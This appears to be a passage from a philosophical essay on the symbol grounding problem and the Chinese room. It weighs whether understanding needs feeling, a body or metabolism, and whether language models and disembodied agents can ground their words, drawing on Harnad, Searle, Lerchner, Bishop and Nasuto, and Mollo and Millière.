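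Harnad calls the gym "a caricature rather than an argument". In the original room, Searle did all the work and could report what he did and did not understand. In the gym, each person does only a small part, so no one's report shows what the whole understands. Harnad says this leaves only Searle's inability to imagine how a gymful of boys could think. He can't imagine how a lump of neurons could think either, he says, though neurons plainly do. On the cocaine, he says that networks model how the brain normally functions, not how drugs affect it.

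Searle objects that the gym was never meant to answer the systems reply. Its point was that a network's formal pattern, whatever carries it out, can't be expected to do what neurons do. If the pattern is not enough and the physical details matter, then the theory has become speculation about neurobiology. Harnad can accept some of this, since he too insists that a simulation lacks the physical powers of what it simulates. But his criterion for which physical powers matter is whether a robot needs them to do everything a person can do, while Searle says only that they must equal the brain's. The philosopher Copeland also rejected the gym argument as fallacious in *The curious case of the Chinese gym* (1993).

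### Does grounding need a purpose?

In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) argues that causal contact with the world is not enough to give a symbol its meaning, because each symbol is causally connected to too many things. Someone's use of the word "gold" has causal connections to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and fake gold. Pointing doesn't identify the right connection either, since a person who points at a cat is also pointing at an animal, a colour and perhaps a flea. Müller thinks the speaker's intention to refer to that metal with that word picks out the right connection. A system that only manipulates meaningless symbols has no intentions, so it can't begin to ground them.

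Müller notes that Searle's man is better placed than a computer to acquire meanings. The man understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it. Müller says that a computer wants nothing, so it would not acquire meanings even if it could.

Harnad's neural network learns "horse" from feedback about whether it has used the name correctly. If an engineer supplies the feedback, the engineer's purposes determine that the category is horses rather than brown things or things with four legs. An animal can get its feedback from the world. If it mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, it falls ill, whatever anyone intended. Harnad says that the connection between a category and its members comes from "a history of behavioral interactions" with them, and a robot that needed to find fuel and avoid damage would have such a history. Its mistakes would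 affect its own functioning, although one could still doubt that they mattered to it.

Müller's argument may also prove too much. A desire to refer to gold is already about gold, so if nothing can be about anything without a prior intention, it is hard to see how a baby's thoughts could ever come to be about anything. Müller suggests that desire is something noncomputational that people have and computers lack, but this doesn't explain how desires come to be about things. He is arguing against the view that the mind is nothing but a digital computer, and he allows that analog or hybrid systems with bodies, a class that includes Harnad's robot, might acquire meanings.

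### Grounding and feeling

Harnad never claimed that grounding was sufficient for a mind. He ended his 1990 paper by admitting that a robot with all our abilities would be "no guarantee" that the model had captured subjective meaning. In his 1993 reply to Searle, he went further and said there is only one kind of meaning, the kind a thought has for someone who is thinking it. He says there is something it is like to think that the cat is on the mat, and without that experience, the words have meaning only for somebody else. A grounded robot's symbols are causally connected to cats and mats, and the robot acts accordingly. Harnad left open whether this makes the symbols' meaning the robot's own or only strengthens the case for interpreting them that way.

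Searle had objected that if "grounding" means the same as content, the word is unnecessary, and if it doesn't, grounding is irrelevant to the mind. Harnad could answer that grounding is the part of the problem engineers can work on, since they can test whether a robot picks out horses but not whether it feels anything when it does. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, argues that Searle's own case depends on feeling too. Searle knows he doesn't understand Chinese because understanding is a conscious state and he can tell he isn't in it. Without that assumption, Harnad says, Searle would have no defence against someone who thought Searle understood Chinese unconsciously.

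The philosopher William Robinson challenged the assumption in *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2011), an online discussion of Harnad's views. He proposed another way to tell that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, based on what the man fails to do rather than what he feels. Suppose a slip of paper says in Chinese that he can have a hamburger whenever he likes by pressing a green button. The man may send back a fluent reply, but however hungry he gets, he won't see any reason to press the button.

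Robinson then imagined a robot with no feelings that has done his shopping for years. It knows the bus schedules and which products are reliable, and when it says it has hooked up his new speakers, it is right. He finds it implausible that such a robot doesn't know what "speaker" means. He thinks feelings matter to whether it would be wrong to dismantle the robot, but not to whether it uses words with meaning.

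Harnad replied that by "understanding" he means the ability together with the feeling. He thought it unlikely that a robot could pass the Total Turing Test without feeling anything, but said that nobody could ever explain why, and that only the robot could know for certain. So he and Robinson could agree about everything the shopping robot does and how it does it, and still disagree about whether it understands. If understanding is knowing what symbols mean, Robinson's description gives strong grounds for saying that the robot understands, and Harnad holds back because he is unsure whether it is conscious.

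## Does understanding need a body, and what kind?

Harnad's robot needs sensors, motors and a lifetime of dealing with objects, but no part of it has to be alive. Some critics think such a body isn't enough, because only a living one could make symbols mean something to their user. Others think a program could ground its symbols without a body.

### Digits between the sensor and the motor

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner argues that an engineered body can't give a computer experience. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the views in the paper are his own. The paper is about consciousness, and its main claim is that running a program can never produce experience, however large the program or the computer.

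Lerchner follows a signal through a robot in three stages. First, sensors turn a physical force, such as heat, into a continuously varying voltage, and a converter that engineers have calibrated turns the voltage into digits. Second, a program, which operates only on digits, uses these to produce others. Third, motors turn the program's output back into physical force. Lerchner calls it the "transduction fallacy" to assume that handling these digits could produce a subject of experience. He compares the robot to a weather model, which doesn't become the atmosphere when it is connected to live instruments.

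The robot's program is in much the same position as Searle's man with the ticker tape, and a brain seems to be too. Light stops at the retina, and everything behind it receives nerve impulses. Ma and Narayanan point out in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) that a neuron either fires or doesn't, so human perception can also be treated as discrete. If converting light into signals cuts a program off from the world, it should cut off the visual cortex as well.

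Lerchner's answer doesn't depend on the three stages. A circuit may settle at stable voltages by itself, but somebody has to decide that one range of voltages counts as "1" and another as "0". Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker, and argues that the mapmaker must already have experiences, because the symbols get their meanings from those experiences. Lerchner concludes that a computation is a conscious being's description of a machine, and so can't make anything conscious. On this view, an organism has experiences because of its physical constitution, regardless of what computation anyone finds in it.

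*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) defends this view with the example of a logic gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output. The gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct.

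The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai replied that consciousness could depend on a machine's causal organisation, which exists whether or not anyone labels it, just as one voltage changes another no matter what people call them. Bishop and Nasuto quote his slogan, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not," and object that "the right causal organisation" is still an abstract type, and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. But the same objection would apply to self-maintaining metabolism, which they think consciousness requires. Metabolism is also a type with many different instances, and a cell doesn't need an observer to be alive.

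Kanai's reply is especially strong when the machine is a robot. Lerchner describes a device whose voltages could equally well represent a melody or stock prices. In a robot that picks up a hamburger, light from the hamburger causes the voltages, and the voltages make the arm close on it. Relabelling the voltages changes neither fact, so a body gives a reason to prefer one interpretation of them to another.

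Lerchner also argues that if running a program gave a robot experience, the chip would have to be capable of experience through its material alone, whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow, because a chip goes through different physical states when it runs different programs, and experience might depend on those states.

Lerchner concedes that a robot with sensors and motors solves the "referential" part of the symbol grounding problem, since its symbols are matched to things outside it. He thinks the robot still lacks real concepts, because nobody can have the concept of red without an experience of red. But people who have been blind from birth know a great deal about colours. Lerchner could say that they build this knowledge from other experiences, but he would then need to show that every concept depends on some experience. Unless he shows this, his argument leaves open whether the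 robot knows what "hamburger" means.

### A body with something at stake

Lerchner says that his argument doesn't depend on biology. Bishop and Nasuto go further and argue that sensors and motors don't give a robot any interest in what happens to it. An animal does have such an interest. Hunger makes it look for food, but also matters to it, because it will die if it doesn't eat. Engineers make and assemble the parts of these "tin-can" robots, as Bishop and Nasuto call them, whereas a living cell continually rebuilds itself. They think meaning begins with this kind of self-maintenance, and they leave open whether an artificial system could achieve it.

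To explain how a symbol can be wrong by the system's own standards, they adopt the philosopher Mark Bickhard's account, in which a representation is correct if acting on it helps the organism maintain itself and incorrect if it doesn't.

But a false belief can help keep an organism alive. A man who believes that every wild mushroom is poisonous is wrong, but he will never be poisoned by one. Perhaps the capacity for meaning first arose in creatures that had to survive, but survival can't be the test of whether each of their beliefs is true.

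Being alive is also far from sufficient for understanding language. Bishop and Nasuto describe *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that gradually stops contracting when something touches it repeatedly. They regard this as real learning, carried out by the cell's own chemistry. *Stentor* has its survival at stake, but it doesn't understand Chinese or any other language. Even if understanding requires a living body, something else must explain most of the difference between *Stentor* and a Chinese speaker.

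### The robot with rat neurons

Bishop and Nasuto draw experimental support from a robot that Nasuto helped build. Kevin Warwick and colleagues described it in *Controlling a mobile robot with a biological brain* (2010). The team grew rat cortical neurons on a grid of electrodes. Signals from the robot's sensors stimulated the neurons, and the neurons' electrical activity controlled the robot's movements.

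The neurons were alive, but Bishop and Nasuto report that the robot showed no evidence of agency or understanding. They conclude that living tissue isn't enough for a mind when engineers use it as a component. In their view, the robot was missing the metabolic organisation of a whole animal.

The first conclusion is reasonable, though few people would have expected a dish of neurons to understand anything. The experiment doesn't support the second, because the culture differed from a rat in many ways. Cultures of this kind contain roughly 100,000 neurons, while a rat's brain has about 200 million. A small number of neurons can still produce complex behaviour, since a fruit fly finds food and courts mates with about 140,000. But a fly's neurons develop into a brain with specialised parts. The rat neurons had lost their original connections and formed new ones in the dish, and they received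 very little information from the robot.

Any of these differences could explain why the robot did so little. An experiment with a small, disorganised culture can't show that metabolism was responsible. Researchers would need to compare two systems with similar neurons, wiring and training, only one of which maintained itself as an animal does.

### Could a machine have something at stake?

The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke (2016), in *The body of knowledge*, also thinks that most robotics takes too narrow a view of the body. Researchers usually treat the body as an interface that carries signals between a program and the world. Ziemke argues that in living things, sensing and acting depend on processes that regulate the body to keep it within the limits it needs to survive. He suggests modelling organisms as layers of such processes.

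Engineers could apply this to a robot that has to find places to recharge. Its symbol for a charging point would then have the function of helping to keep the robot running, as an animal's recognition of food helps to keep the animal alive.

Bishop and Nasuto could object that an engineer chose the robot's needs, but animals didn't choose theirs either, since evolution set them. A better objection is that the robot doesn't make or repair its own parts, though it isn't obvious why this should matter to meaning. A patient on dialysis depends on a machine that other people built and maintain, and her words mean what they meant before. Because she still has a living body, the example doesn't show that a robot could understand without one, but it does suggest that outside help with self-maintenance doesn't prevent understanding.

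Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one example of a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and think that an equally demanding goal in a digital environment could also produce intelligence. As they point out, the fact that all intelligent agents so far have been organisms doesn't show that intelligence requires an organism.

However, their claim is about intelligence, which they define as the ability to have goals, predict, understand causes and learn from experience. They say even an "uncaring" algorithm could be intelligent. Bishop and Nasuto could accept this and still deny that the algorithm's symbols mean anything to it.

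### Must a language model be part of a robot?

Large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word in vast collections of human writing, are a new example in this old dispute. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad argues that such a model is still like someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but a model that has only text can't ground even those.

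A correspondent of Harnad's compared language models to blind people, who learn about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad agrees that people can learn a great deal this way, but a blind person already understands many words through touch, hearing and action and uses them to understand the rest, while a language model has no such words to start from. He thinks a language model "would have a shot at" understanding if it were part of a robot that could learn to recognise and manipulate things, provided the robot's abilities came close to those his Total Turing Test requires.

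The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2025), whose title refers to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models compute with. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and argue that the important one here is reference, the connection between an internal state and what it is about. They use a kind of theory on which a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and learning or evolution preserved the state because it carried that information.

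Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet this condition, especially those trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, and a rater marks the answer down. Training then strengthens whatever leads the model to say "Paris". The real tower's location has helped shape the model through the rater, even though the model has never had a camera. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

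Harnad says that he only skimmed Mollo and Millière's paper, and that they seem to be discussing something other than what he meant by grounding. He objects that vectors are still symbols, and that a model's words have meaning for its readers but not for the model. The first objection is correct but hardly weakens their argument, because they say that the grounding problem arises again for vectors. On the second, he insists that the connection that matters is the ability to recognise and manipulate what a word names, but this restates his own requirement without showing that theirs is wrong.

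Harnad's requirement also needs some adjustment, since a woman who could no longer sense or handle apples would still know what they are. Harnad could reply that she learned the word when she had those abilities. But then her history matters, and he needs to explain why a history of correction by human raters is the wrong kind of history.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) allow that a model's internal states may track features of the world, but argue that this tracking is "parasitic" on the people who wrote the text it was trained on. For example, people who wrote about Paris had seen the city or relied on others who had, while the model has learned patterns in how people describe it.

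This kind of borrowing doesn't prevent reference. Most people who know the Eiffel Tower's location learned it from somebody else, but they still refer to the tower when they talk about it. They also have direct experience of buildings and cities, however, while a text-only model has borrowed everything. Mollo and Millière may therefore be right that the model's words refer, and Harnad may also be right that the model doesn't know what they mean.

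Floridi and colleagues doubt that cameras or robot arms would help today's models, because the models would still process digital representations of sensor data and lack human experience. Their view is close to Lerchner's and faces the same difficulty about nerve impulses.

### Comparing models' concepts with people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that lacking a body affects how well language models capture human concepts. They used 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with about 3,500. Some ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning was, had no direct connection with the senses. Others recorded how strongly people experienced a concept through a sense such as smell or touch, or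 through action with a body part such as the hand or foot.

The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate the words, and compared their ratings with the human ones. The models matched people most closely on the non-sensory ratings, less closely on the sensory ones and least closely on those about action. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on ratings related to vision.

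One would expect this pattern if text leaves out some of what people learn through their bodies. But the four models are several generations old, and the results don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform. Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, still say that visual training narrows the gap without closing it, but they rely on earlier evidence and did not repeat the comparison with newer models.

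Agreement with human ratings doesn't settle whether a model understands, either. Someone blind from birth might give "rainbow" an unusual rating for vision and still know what a rainbow is. A model that had memorised the published ratings could match them exactly without knowing what any of the words meant.

### Grounding without a body

Sendra-Arranz and colleagues tested whether simulated agents could agree on names for things they had never encountered in language. Each agent combined a text-only language model with a program that encodes images and a memory that links images to words. In each round, two agents saw the same artificial picture of an alien creature, rock or object, and each chose an invented word for it. They then learned whether their words matched and adjusted their confidence in those words.

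With five agents and five pictures, the first match came in round 35 and the last failure in round 165. By round 200, all of them used the same word for each picture. The agents had no bodies, but their new words depended on what was in the pictures, not only on other words.

The agents therefore had part of what Harnad requires, the ability to recognise what a word names. But they couldn't manipulate the creatures and objects they named, which existed only in pictures. The image program had also learned beforehand from pictures that people had described in words. The experiment shows that agents without bodies can attach new names to images, but not that they know anything more about what they have named.

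Ma and Narayanan describe a language model agent that can also act. It moves around the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. A person sets it a task, such as earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent might sell code repairs or small programs, compare the returns and put more effort into whatever worked best. Ma and Narayanan take grounding to mean that symbols have consistent, causal connections to things outside the symbol system, and those things can be digital.

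This seems right for some words, such as "file". If the agent deletes a file and then tries to open it, the attempt fails. The agent can recognise files, change them and find out that it was wrong about them. This is the sort of contact that Harnad wants a robot to have with apples, and having arms would not improve the agent's contact with files.

The word "hamburger" is harder for the agent to understand, because it would know hamburgers only through messages, prices and photographs. It could still order one for its human partner and receive a complaint that the hamburger was burned to a crisp, which Schank's program couldn't do. The agent also relies on its partner to do things it can't, such as proving to a website that a human is present. Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn how physical things behave, though they don't think intelligence requires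 that knowledge.

The agent's direct contact with files doesn't automatically give meaning to the rest of its vocabulary. Harnad's 1,000 grounded words can differ from person to person, but they must be enough to define all the others, directly or indirectly. An agent that had directly grounded only words such as "file", "link" and "password" would have trouble defining "hot" or "chew", and it is hard to explain what a hamburger is without words like those.
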